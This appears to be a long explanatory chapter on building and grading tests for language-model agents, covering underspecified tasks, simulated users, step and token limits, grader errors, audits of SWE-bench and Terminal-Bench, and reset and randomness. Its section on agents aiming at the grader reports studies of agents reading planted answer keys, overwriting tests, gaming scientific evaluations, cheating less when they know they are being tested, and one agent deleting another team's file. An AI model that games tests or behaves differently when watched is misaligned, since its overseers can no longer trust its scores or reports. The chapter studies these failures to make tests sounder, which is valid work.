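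In one worked example, a purchasing manager asks whether "our APAC vendors", the company's suppliers in Asia and the Pacific, are "actually hitting the mark this quarter". The manager doesn't say what the mark is. The agent has two tables, a log of 800 deliveries and a list of 200 company policies. One policy sets a target of 90% for on-time deliveries. Of the 96 relevant deliveries in the log, 78 (81.25%) were on time, so the suppliers are missing the target.

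An agent can go wrong in several ways. The log returns 50 rows at a time, so an agent that reads only the first page works from incomplete data. Another policy sets an 85% target for a different measure. An agent that uses this target still reaches the right verdict, since 81.25% falls short of both, so the grader also checks which target the agent used. Eight deliveries are labeled APAC although their region changed during the quarter.

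This task is hard, but it would become underspecified if the policy with the 90% target were deleted. The request would be the same and the agent could still compute 81.25%, but it couldn't find out by searching whether that is good enough. The original task may have a similar gap. The intended answer covers only metals suppliers because the manager buys metals, and an agent that cannot find out who is asking would have no reason to leave out the other suppliers.

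Low scores alone can't show whether a task is difficult or broken. Noronha and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 eight times on every task and called a task hard if its mean score was below 0.30. With one set of generation settings, 10% of the tasks were hard, and with a more demanding set, 39% were. There is reason to believe that these tasks are difficult rather than broken, because the system computes each answer by carrying out the intended solution on the finished tables.

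A competent person asks when information is missing. A question is reasonable if the environment can't supply the answer and the answer would change what the agent does. With the policy deleted, the agent should ask the manager for the target, but it shouldn't ask which column of the log records late deliveries, because it can look that up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a similar rule for a commercial model, which fills routine gaps from context, asks when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for a reply before making consequential decisions.

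Many tests, such as METR's runs of GPT-5 in Codex, have no user to answer the agent's questions. If the instructions in such a test leave out a fact the agent needs, the test's author should put that fact in the environment or accept every reasonable interpretation of the instructions. Otherwise, the test needs to include someone the agent can ask.

### Simulated users

τ-bench supplies that someone with a second language model. It plays the customer from a private script, which contains the customer's details and wishes, and the agent has to draw them out in conversation while it follows the company's rules. In the telephone-support tasks of the successor, τ²-bench, the customer can also act, for example by changing a setting on the phone. The state of the world may then change without any action by the agent.

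*OSWorld 2.0* uses a simulated user more sparingly, for tasks in which evidence is missing or records conflict. The user answers only from a fixed set of facts about the task, so that the agent cannot complete the task just by asking questions. If the agent needs an employee number, for example, it should find it in last year's report.

The simulated user is part of the environment, so its mistakes affect the agent's score. Suppose the script describes a customer who wants to move a flight to 12 May and will pay up to $100. If the simulated user mentions both facts in its first message, the task becomes easier than intended. If it gives the wrong date, the agent can do everything right and still fail. It might also accept a $150 change, or end the conversation before the agent has made the booking. In the log, these last two errors look much like the agent's own.

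The simulator's errors add up over a conversation. If it has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in each reply, ten replies spoil $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%, of the episodes, and even a perfect agent can't score much above 90%. This mattered little when GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks, but the simulator's mistakes may account for most of the remaining failures among agents near the ceiling.

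The model chosen to simulate the user may also favour some agents. *OSWorld 2.0* uses Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the six tasks that require the agent to ask the user a question, Claude Opus 4.7 earned 52.0% of the available credit and GPT-5.5 earned 43.1%. The paper attributes this gap to Opus being better at pausing to ask when it needs to. That may be right, but six tasks is a small sample, and a Claude user may interpret questions from a Claude agent more accurately than questions from other agents. Running the same agents with a different model as the user would show how much of the gap depends on the simulator.

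### OSWorld 2.0: a morning's work

Most tasks in the original *OSWorld* take a person a few minutes. The 108 workflows in *OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026, take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per workflow, compared with about 30 steps per task in the original.

In one task, the instruction is to submit an expense claim. The agent has to read the company's guidelines, fill in an old-fashioned web form and match receipts in an email account with charges at a bank. The form requires employee details that the agent can find only in an earlier claim. While the agent is working, a new email changes what it should claim. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user can resolve. The short instruction therefore implies many requirements, most of which are in the starting state.

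Ten of the 108 tasks include messages that change the task midway, which test whether the agent keeps checking for new information after it has made a plan. An agent can also fail such a task without reaching the difficulty it was meant to test, so the researchers went through the runs of three models and recorded whether each agent had handled the difficulty, failed because of it or never encountered it. According to their analysis, agents rarely fail at clicking or coding. More often they lose track of a requirement, miss a new message, guess instead of asking, or submit without checking.

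The workflows use realistic materials, but fewer of them come from professionals than their name suggests. A small team of trained annotators wrote about 90% of them after studying tutorials, documentation and online discussions. Interviews with people in the relevant jobs produced good tasks but were expensive and contributed only a small fraction. The team also had language models propose tasks, but many proposals combined unrelated operations.

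The best agent at release, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the workflows. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, but none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

By early December 2026, Claude Opus 5 led Snorkel AI's leaderboard for *OSWorld 2.0* with 44.33%, more than double the June record. A second entry for Opus 5, also at maximum effort, scored 31.43%, which is still about 50% higher than the best result at release. Steel.dev identifies this second entry as Snorkel AI's own run. Steel.dev also lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7%, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading. A new release in August also changed some tasks, so the size of the improvement since June is uncertain.

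### Limits on steps, tokens and time

An episode of *OSWorld 2.0* ends when the agent declares that it has finished or reaches a limit, usually 500 steps. The leaderboard also has results for shorter limits. This table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with the average partial score in brackets:

| Model | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 (46.7) | 13.0 (49.5) | 13.0 (49.5) |
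| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | 4.6 (20.3) | 13.0 (39.8) | 13.9 (49.1) |

The stopping rule can change which model ranks first. With a limit of 150 steps, GPT-5.5 completes almost three times as many tasks as Opus 4.7, but with 500, Opus is slightly ahead. GPT-5.5 batches its actions and needs only about 95 steps per task, so the shorter limit seldom affects it. The benefit of extra steps also varies by agent. Navigator n2's partial score rises from 45.5% to 62.0% between 150 and 300 steps but gains only another 3.2 points by 500, according to the *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) from Yutori, which makes Navigator n2.

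A limit on tokens would favour different agents than a limit on steps would. Opus 4.8 with batched actions takes about as many steps per task as GPT-5.5 (103 against 95) but writes about 224,000 tokens against 37,000. A cap of 100,000 tokens would cut off a typical Opus run about halfway through but would not affect a typical GPT-5.5 run.

Clock time depends on the speed of the model and of the computers that run it. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) cites measurements by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes per task and took more than four minutes to begin its answer. If every reply took four minutes, the 900-second limit on `hello-world` would allow only three. A model could then fail to create a one-line file because it takes too long to reply, which is a fair result only if the test is meant to measure speed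 as well as terminal use.

A limit can make a task impossible, as it did in some of the Terminal-Bench tasks that needed repair. No single limit suits every purpose. Steps are easy to count, tokens track cost more closely, and clock time matters most to a user who is waiting. Evaluators can avoid choosing one limit by publishing scores at several, as the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard does for steps.

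### Whether the world waits

CartPole's simulation pauses between calls to `step`, so the time an agent takes to choose an action doesn't affect the next state. A real pole would keep moving while a person decided how to balance it. In practice, most tests for language-model agents also wait, because a folder of files doesn't change while the model computes, although the computer's clock keeps running.

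A live desktop may change while the agent is deciding what to do. Six tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* have screens that keep changing, including a booking page with a moving pop-up. By the time the agent has seen a screenshot and decided where to click, the pop-up has moved, so the task is harder for a slower model. *OSWorld 2.0* also inserts a three-second pause after every action. Opus 4.7 takes 318 single actions per task, so the pauses add up to about 16 minutes.

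A task can introduce new information after a set number of steps or after a set time. If an email arrives after the agent's fiftieth step, every agent receives it after the same number of actions. If it arrives after ten minutes, a fast agent may already have submitted the form, while a slow one is still reading the guidelines and can include the change without extra work. Timing by the clock is closer to how an office works, but the result then depends on the agent's speed as well as its ability to notice and respond to the change.

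One solution is to report speed beside the score. In OpenAI's simulations on the part of *OSWorld 2.0* that works offline, GPT-6 Astra earned 72.6% of the available credit in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol earned 65.7% in about 75 minutes. With a one-hour limit, the gap between their scores would probably be much larger than seven points.

### A business with no last day

An expense claim is finished when the agent submits it, but running a shop has no natural end, so the designer has to choose one. In Vending-Bench, a test from the company Andon Labs, the agent manages a simulated vending machine. It orders stock from suppliers, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and its score is the money it has at the end. Bankruptcy can end the run early. Otherwise, it stops on the last day the designer chose.

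That choice affects what a good agent should do. Suppose $300 of stock sells for $20 a day over 30 days and brings in $600. Ten days before the end, the same order brings in only $200, so placing it loses $100. A real owner would order anyway, because the remaining stock would still sell after the end date. If the score counts only cash and the agent knows the date, it should let the machine run empty. An agent driving a racing car has the same incentive to cross the finish line too fast to survive the next bend. Counting unsold stock at its purchase price would remove most of the problem. Hiding the last day would also remove it, but then the agent wouldn't know the terms of its goal.

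An open-ended business also has no maximum score, unlike CartPole, where 490 points out of 500 is nearly perfect. Agentpedia reports best final balances of $5,787.43 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $5,680.26 for Claude Fable 5, a difference of under 2%. Unless a person or a simple program has run the same business for comparison, readers can't tell whether either agent ran the machine well or missed most of the available profit. More thinking didn't reliably earn more money. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 did best at high effort, not at maximum effort.

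## Success: how an outcome is graded

In CartPole, the agent earns a point for every step the pole stays up, and success has no other definition, so the reward can't be wrong. A language-model agent gets its goal in words, and someone has to write a grader that detects whether the agent reached it. The grader may not match the stated goal. Zhu and colleagues say that a test has *outcome validity* when its grader reports success if and only if the agent has done the task, whereas task validity concerns whether doing the task requires the ability being tested. A grader can lack outcome validity by accepting bad work or by rejecting good work.

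The code-repair folder allows both errors. Its only test checks that `add(2, 3)` equals 5, so this function passes:

```python
def add(a, b):
    return 5
```

An `add` function can pass the one test the agent sees and still be wrong for almost every other pair of numbers. A second test hidden from the agent, such as one checking that `add(10, -4)` equals 6, would catch the error.

For the opposite error, suppose the grader searches pytest's printout for the word "failed". This works in the folder as it stands, because a failing run ends with "1 failed in 0.12s". Then the project gains a login page, and a programmer adds a test that the page turns away a wrong password. In its more detailed mode, pytest lists every test by name:

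```
test_calc.py::test_add PASSED                            [ 50%]
test_login.py::test_failed_login PASSED                  [100%]
```

A grader that searches pytest's output for the word "failed" can reject correct code, because the word may appear in the name of a test that passed. A better grader would check pytest's exit code, which is 0 when every test passes.

### Final states and tests

A final-state check compares the environment at the end of the episode with the state it should be in. For the order of two desk lamps, it would check the shop's database for one order with the right item and quantity. The agent can reach that state by any route, which is the main advantage of this kind of grader.

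Zhu and colleagues set three conditions for checking the end state. The acceptable end states must include every one that a correct solution can produce. The check must also cover things that should have stayed the same, such as the customer's other orders. And the target state must be complex enough that an agent can't reach it by making a trivial change or none. τ-bench violated the last condition when it gave credit to an agent that did nothing.

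CVE-Bench, in which agents attack deliberately vulnerable web applications, graded one type of attack by checking the database's log for a certain command. The command could appear there without having run, so the grader counted some failed attacks as successes, which inflated the success rate by 32.5 percentage points. The original OSWorld could make the reverse error and grade successful attempts as failures. Some of its graders located information on live websites by the internal labels in the page source, and when the sites changed their layout, 13 of the 46 browser tasks stopped working. This could lower an agent's score on those tasks by up to 28 points.

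When the outcome is a program, the grader can run it. A unit test calls one function with chosen inputs, as `test_add` does. Fuzz testing generates many inputs automatically and compares the program's answers with those of a correct version, which would expose `return 5`. The inputs still have to be varied enough to reveal errors. Zhu and colleagues give the example of relu, a function that returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If all the test inputs are negative, a program that always returns 0 passes. KernelBench had a similar flaw. Its tests varied the numbers in the data but never the data's shape or layout in memory, so it overestimated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

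### Partial credit

The graders above give 1 or 0, which says little about a long task that no agent finishes. Weighted checkpoints divide the task into parts and give points for each. For an expense claim, the weights might be:

| Checkpoint | Points |
|---|---|
| Employee details are correct | 1 |
| Every receipt matches a bank charge | 3 |
| The amounts reflect the late email | 3 |
| The claim is in the system | 3 |

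An agent that misses the email but does everything else earns 7 points out of 10, even though the company receives a wrong claim. If the designer had given the email one point and the employee details three, the same work would earn 9. The task itself does not determine which weights are right.

An average of partial scores doesn't show how credit is spread across tasks. Suppose one agent earns half the points on each of 100 tasks and finishes none, while another finishes 50 tasks and earns nothing on the rest. Both average 50%. Someone who needs finished tasks should prefer the second agent, but a researcher who wants to know where agents get stuck learns more from the first. *OSWorld 2.0* reports both the share of tasks completed and the average partial score, so readers can tell such agents apart.

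Checkpoints are safest when they describe results rather than steps. A checkpoint such as "opened last year's report" penalises an agent that found the employee number somewhere else. Grading against a log of one person's clicks has the same weakness.

### Models and experts as judges

A market analysis or a slide deck has no single correct final state, and no program can test it. One option is to have a second language model grade the agent's work against a rubric, or list of criteria. For the purchasing manager's question about suppliers in Asia and the Pacific, the criteria could be that the answer gives the on-time rate as 81.25%, compares it with the 90% target and concludes that the suppliers are missing the target. Narrow criteria like these leave much less to the grading model's taste than a broad one such as "Is the analysis insightful?"

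Zhu and colleagues recommend measuring a model judge's accuracy, self-consistency and agreement with people before relying on it, and making sure that text in the agent's answer can't manipulate it. WebArena used a model judge without testing it this way. The judge accepted an empty reply on tasks where the right answer was that no answer existed. This error and loose text matching together raised scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points.

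Agreement needs a correction for luck, since two judges who both approve 90% of everything will agree most of the time even if they choose at random. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate to expect by chance. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, had inexpensive models decide which of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 were defective. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed on 79 tasks, or 88.8%. Their kappa was 0.77, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 51%. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o agreed on only 69 tasks, for a kappa of 0.55. Even a kappa of 1 wouldn't show that the judges were right, because they could share the same blind spot.

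The remaining option is to have professionals in the field grade the work, as they can notice faults that nobody thought to put in a rubric. GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses tasks from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compare a model's work with a professional's on the same task, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call a tie.

Expert comparison measures a model only relative to the particular professionals it is compared with. A model that wins half the comparisons is about as good as those professionals, and if their work was poor, so is the model's. The score also depends on how ties are treated. If experts prefer the model in 35% of cases, prefer the person in 50% and call the remaining 15% ties, the model scores 35% if ties don't count and 50% if they do. Expert comparison is also too slow and expensive to repeat every time a harness is updated.

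### What grading errors do to a score

Suppose an agent truly succeeds in 40% of its runs, and the grader accepts 95% of successful runs and 10% of failed ones. Out of 100 runs, 40 succeed and the grader accepts 38 of them. The other 60 fail and the grader accepts 6 of them, so the reported score is 44%.

In general, if $p$ is the true success rate, $g$ the share of good results that the grader accepts and $e$ the share of bad ones, the reported score is

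$$r = g\,p + e\,(1 - p).$$

Solving for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{r - e}{g - e} = \frac{0.44 - 0.10}{0.95 - 0.10} = 0.40.$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. It requires values for $g$ and $e$, which experts can estimate by checking a sample of results by hand, though small samples give rough estimates. If the experts find 50 bad results and the grader had accepted 5 of them, the best estimate of $e$ is 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 22%. With a reported score of 44%, the true rate could then be between 30% and 44%, before counting any other source of uncertainty.

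The bigger problem is that the formula treats $e$ as a fixed property of the grader, when it also depends on which bad results the grader is given. A decent grader catches most ordinary failures, such as programs that crash or give wrong numbers. An agent that aims at the grader produces bad results *because* they pass. Suppose such an agent still succeeds in 40% of runs, but half of its bad results pass. Its score is then 38 + 30 = 68%, and the correction, which still assumes that 10% of bad results pass, leaves it at 68%. A better agent that succeeds in half of its runs and makes only ordinary mistakes would score 52.5% and rank below it.

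The error rate can change during a test. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with six models and 20,111 agents, in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those whose earlier record had been empty. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. An error rate measured on agents working alone is therefore a poor predictor of the same agents' error rate in a team.

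### Auditing the graders

The most systematic attempt to find such faults is the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025. They based it on 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies use or that had won academic awards, published reports of defects, and their own experience. Its checks cover tasks, outcomes and reporting. They then scored ten of the benchmarks, giving a point for each check satisfied, and ran experiments to confirm the suspected faults and measure their size.

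Seven of the ten had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Eight didn't acknowledge weaknesses in their own design. The sizes of the faults aren't directly comparable. The 31 points for KernelBench come from re-examining programs that an AI system had produced. In SWE-Lancer, another coding benchmark, an agent could score 100% without doing any of the tasks by overwriting the tests that graded it, but published SWE-Lancer scores aren't necessarily wrong because of this.

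Users filed more than 50 reports of defects in Terminal-Bench 2.0 within months of its release, even though its makers had reviewed every task and tried to exploit the tasks themselves beforehand. Buchanan and colleagues built a process to sort through the reports. One agent gathers a task's files, records of earlier runs and public complaints. A second agent identifies the defect and drafts a repair. The reference solution is then rerun to check whether it still passes, and a human maintainer makes the decision.

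The process works as a filter but couldn't replace the maintainers. It flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 on the final list of repaired tasks, and missed the other 8, for a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%. These figures probably overstate its accuracy, since its own suggestions helped shape the list. On 34 tasks from a different collection, Harbor-Index, it flagged 14, and human reviewers confirmed 12. The defects it missed there included a wrong answer in an answer key and a question with two plausible answers, which only someone who knows the subject would spot.

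In 16 of Terminal-Bench's 28 defective tasks, the tests did not match the instruction. In one task, `query-optimize`, the agent has to speed up a database query. The tests required the database file to remain byte-for-byte identical, but the instruction didn't mention this. Twelve tasks had broken because outside software or websites had changed, and eight had too little memory, disk space or time. Some tasks had more than one defect.

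Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both the old version and the repaired one, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Scores rose by as much as 12 points. Five tasks accounted for 62.7% of the total change in pass rates among the repaired tasks. At most 15% of attempts at these five passed before the repairs, and more than half passed afterwards, mainly because the old tests had often rejected valid solutions. But the two weakest agents, which had scored below 40%, lost accuracy. Some repairs had made tasks stricter, and 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, so weak agents rarely solved them even when the grading was fair.

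The ranking hardly changed. No agent moved more than three places, and the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958. This measure, Spearman's $\rho$, comes from the number of places $d$ that each of $n$ agents moves:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}.$$

With 19 agents and no ties, a rank correlation of 0.958 means that the squared changes in rank add up to about 48, as if twelve agents had each moved two places. The ranking therefore still shows roughly which agents are best. It doesn't help in comparing a new agent's score on version 2.1 with an old agent's score on 2.0, because a 12-point gain could come entirely from the repairs.

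### SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI hired programmers to pick out the 500 sound tasks that make up SWE-bench Verified. It withdrew its support for the benchmark in February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, which recommends the newer SWE-bench Pro. According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that one of its models repeatedly failed and found 59.4% of them flawed. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests relied on function names that the instruction didn't give. In 18.8%, they checked for features unrelated to the problem in the instruction.

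Both defects result from how the benchmark grades solutions. Its tests come from a human programmer's change to the project, so they fit that programmer's solution. If the programmer called a new function `parse_date` and the agent calls it `read_date`, the agent's code may work correctly and still fail the tests.

OpenAI audited tasks that a model had failed, so the 59.4% defect rate applies to those tasks and not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the 500, and there may be more among the unaudited tasks. By September 2026, however, Claude Opus 5 was passing 97% of the benchmark, which leaves 15 failures. If the benchmark had not changed since the audit, Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed tasks.

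A strong model may pass tests that demand unstated details because it guesses the conventional name for a function, or because it has seen the answer. SWE-bench's projects are public, and the audit found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini could reproduce exact fixes, which is evidence that the solutions were in their training data. When no one could infer the required details from the instruction, a pass is better evidence of memory than of skill. The very high scores therefore don't show that the graders were sound.

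These concerns also apply to SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks also come from the history of real projects. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since examined it in a similar way, using software that reviews models' attempts and the records of their failures to find likely flaws. Whale Alert reports that OpenAI also plans to rely on privately written tests such as GDPval, which are less likely to have appeared in models' training data.

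### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Even sound tests check only part of what a project needs from a change. Its maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, also care whether the change is readable and fits the rest of the code. METR (2026) had four maintainers review 296 changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks, to study how often they would accept, or merge, them. The maintainers work on three of the benchmark's projects, which The Decoder lists as scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, the testing tool from the code-repair example.

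METR found that maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the agent-written changes that passed the tests. According to a summary by daily.dev, a news service for programmers, the merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark's score. Maintainers might reject a change one day that they would accept on another, so METR also had them review human-written changes and adjusted for the result. As a hypothetical example, if maintainers approved only 70% of the human changes that the projects had in fact merged, an approval rate of 35% for agents would count as 35/70, or 50%. The finding of roughly one half holds after METR's adjustment.

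The maintainers' reasons for rejecting these changes included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to fix the main problem. Passing a change that doesn't fix the problem is a grading error whatever the score is meant to measure. A clumsy but working fix should pass if the score measures whether the agent can repair the bug, but not if it measures whether the agent can do a programmer's job.

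METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of better work, because the agents weren't given the chance to revise a rejected change in response to comments, as a human developer would be. They also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the study is more informative about the tests than about current agents.

FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the best result in its comparison. That is far below the 97% on SWE-bench Verified, but the two benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their grading, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the stricter standard.

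### When agents aim at the grader

An agent might write `return 5` because it misunderstood the task, or because it saw that this would pass. Satisfying the grader while defeating the task's purpose is called reward hacking. Measuring how many tasks allow reward hacking requires a different experiment from measuring how often agents do it.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports on 1,860 command-line tasks from five collections, including Terminal-Bench. Three models were told to find ways to pass without solving the task, and they succeeded on 22% of the tasks. Suppose an agent solves 40% of the tasks honestly and cheats wherever it can on the rest. If 22% of those remaining tasks also have loopholes, its score would rise from 40% to 40 + 0.22 × 60, or about 53%.

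The second question is harder, because someone has to decide which runs were cheating. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, avoid most of that judgement by planting the opportunity themselves. To each of Terminal-Bench 2.1's 89 tasks they added a folder called `admin`, which holds the reference solution and the tests, as though someone had left them there by accident. Software in the container records every access to those files. They ran five agents on all the tasks under five different prompts, from no warning at all to an explicit ban on reading the folder. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent used the planted files:

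| Model | No warning | May contain a vulnerability | May contain an information leak | Don't access solutions or tests | Don't read `admin` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

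For four of the five models, a general warning to avoid unintended shortcuts cut the rate by about half, and more specific warnings cut it much further. Gemini's rate rose from 41 runs to 52 with the general warning, but this may be chance. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because designers can't warn an agent about a loophole they haven't found. Agents also cheated more on harder tasks. Half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the episode, so cheating was often not a last resort.

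Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound, since other loopholes go unrecorded. But the rates could also be too high. A note in the folder describes the files as reference solutions and tests for validating the benchmark, but doesn't forbid opening them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. The software counts this as a hack, although many users would call it reasonable use of what was in the folder. The runs with a warning are better evidence of cheating, and the clearest are those in which the agent had explicit orders. In one of these, GLM-5.2 ran the forbidden scripts and then reasoned that the ban covered only reading them.

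A model's cheating rate on one such test is a poor predictor of its rate on another. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and a model can pass only by cheating. All four cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks there, but on at most 2% in a third benchmark, EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four on the test with planted files and the lowest on ImpossibleBench.

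Other measurements use broader definitions. The UK's AI Security Institute counts any forbidden or out-of-scope action that an agent takes to reach its goal. In its cybersecurity tests, it found such actions in 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026). The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the safety-testing company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and each variant runs five times (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026).

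GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate on the tracker, 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are both at 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon is at 8.0% and Grok 4.7 is at 50.9%. The intervals are wide because there are so few scenarios. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which makes its rank among the better models uncertain, but a margin of that size could not close the gap between the lowest and highest rates. Gray Swan's examples also include failures other than fooling a grader. In one, an agent assigned to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. That is a serious failure, but it is a different kind from reading an answer key, and an average over both kinds doesn't tell a test designer how far to trust a score.

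Agents may also cheat less when they know that someone is measuring whether they cheat. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was quick, and peralice calls it "very tentative". It used a single environment, chosen because Fable 5.2 cheated in it. If the effect is general, a low rate of cheating on a recognisable test is weak evidence of how an agent behaves elsewhere.

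Designers can reduce the opportunities for cheating, whatever the agent's inclinations. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found cheating rates from 0% to 13.9%. Simple changes to the environments cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed as many tasks as before. Detection has also improved. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests, a model as judge and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection little.

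Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, combined both approaches. They asked agents to improve published scientific models. In the pilot, the agents worked in the original researchers' folders, had access to the test data and reported their own scores. They gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks, for example by reporting results on a favourable part of the data or writing the final outputs directly into the code. For the main study, Zhong and colleagues repaired the tasks, kept the test data away from the agents, had a separate agent compute the scores and had a third inspect each run for misconduct. The inspector flagged no misconduct. Inspectors from three model families had caught every known case of cheating in the pilot, so poor detection probably doesn't explain this result, though the agents could have used a trick that none of the inspectors would recognise.

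## Repeatability: resets, randomness and computing resources

Even with a sound grader, the same agent can pass a task one day and fail it the next. The model may have written something different, the environment may have behaved differently, the computer may have run short of memory, or someone may have changed the test. Running the test more often helps with only some of these problems.

### What a reset has to restore

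In CartPole, `reset` with the same seed returns exactly the same four numbers. Larger simulators can be just as exact. *GzDRL* (2026), a system for training agents in the Gazebo robot simulator, repeated a hovering task five times with one seed and got learning curves that coincided, while five different seeds gave curves that varied widely.

Ordinary software keeps its state in more places. Suppose an agent has ordered the two desk lamps, and the next episode should begin as if it hadn't:

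| What to restore | Copy of the shop in a container | Live shop |
|---|---|---|
| Files, such as a saved invoice | Start a new container | Delete them from the agent's computer |
| Database: the order, the stock count | Start a new container | Cancel the order, which stays on record |
| Clock | Usually the real time, so a discount may have expired | The real time |
| Account: basket, login, history | Start a new container | The shop may remember the agent or block it |
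| Remote services: payment, courier, email | Replace them with imitations | Nobody can recall a delivered email |

Containers make it easy to restore most of an environment's starting state. *SkillsBench* (2026), for example, deletes each container after one attempt so that nothing carries over to the next. The match is still not exact, because the clock keeps running and many tasks use the internet. Terminal-Bench 2.0 used fixed, prebuilt containers, but its makers still had to repair problems caused by changes in outside software.

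Attempts can also interfere with each other. In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), Justin Bauer, one of the benchmark's reviewers, describes running reference solutions in parallel and back to back, which exposed failures that would not appear in a single clean run.

On a live website, the designer controls almost none of the state. The first Terminal-Bench had a task called `download-youtube`. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) reports that YouTube kept changing its defences against automated downloads, so a solution that worked one day might not work the next. Two agents that attempted it a week apart may have faced different tasks, and no one could tell from logs of their actions how much the tasks differed. This is a good reason to run copies of websites, as WebArena does, though a copy lacks whatever the real site has added since the copy was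 made.

### Sticky actions

Exact resets can let an agent succeed by memorisation, as Atari researchers discovered early. The original Arcade Learning Environment had no randomness, so the same sequence of button presses always gave the same game. An agent could get a high score by memorising a sequence, without looking at the screen.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) introduced *sticky actions* to prevent agents from succeeding by replaying memorised actions. At each step, with probability $\varsigma$, the environment ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one. If $\varsigma$ is 0.25 and a memorised sequence presses a different button at each of 20 steps, the chance that it plays out as planned is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. An agent that watches the screen can correct for a repeated press at the next step.

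*Dopamine* (2018), a Google framework for such experiments, compared two learning algorithms with and without sticky actions. Scores typically fell with them, but the better algorithm stayed ahead. Sticky actions made the test harder to pass by memorizing actions, yet researchers could still repeat it statistically because the value of $\varsigma$ is published. The changes to YouTube are also a form of randomness, but nobody knows their distribution.

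### Sixty thousand attempts

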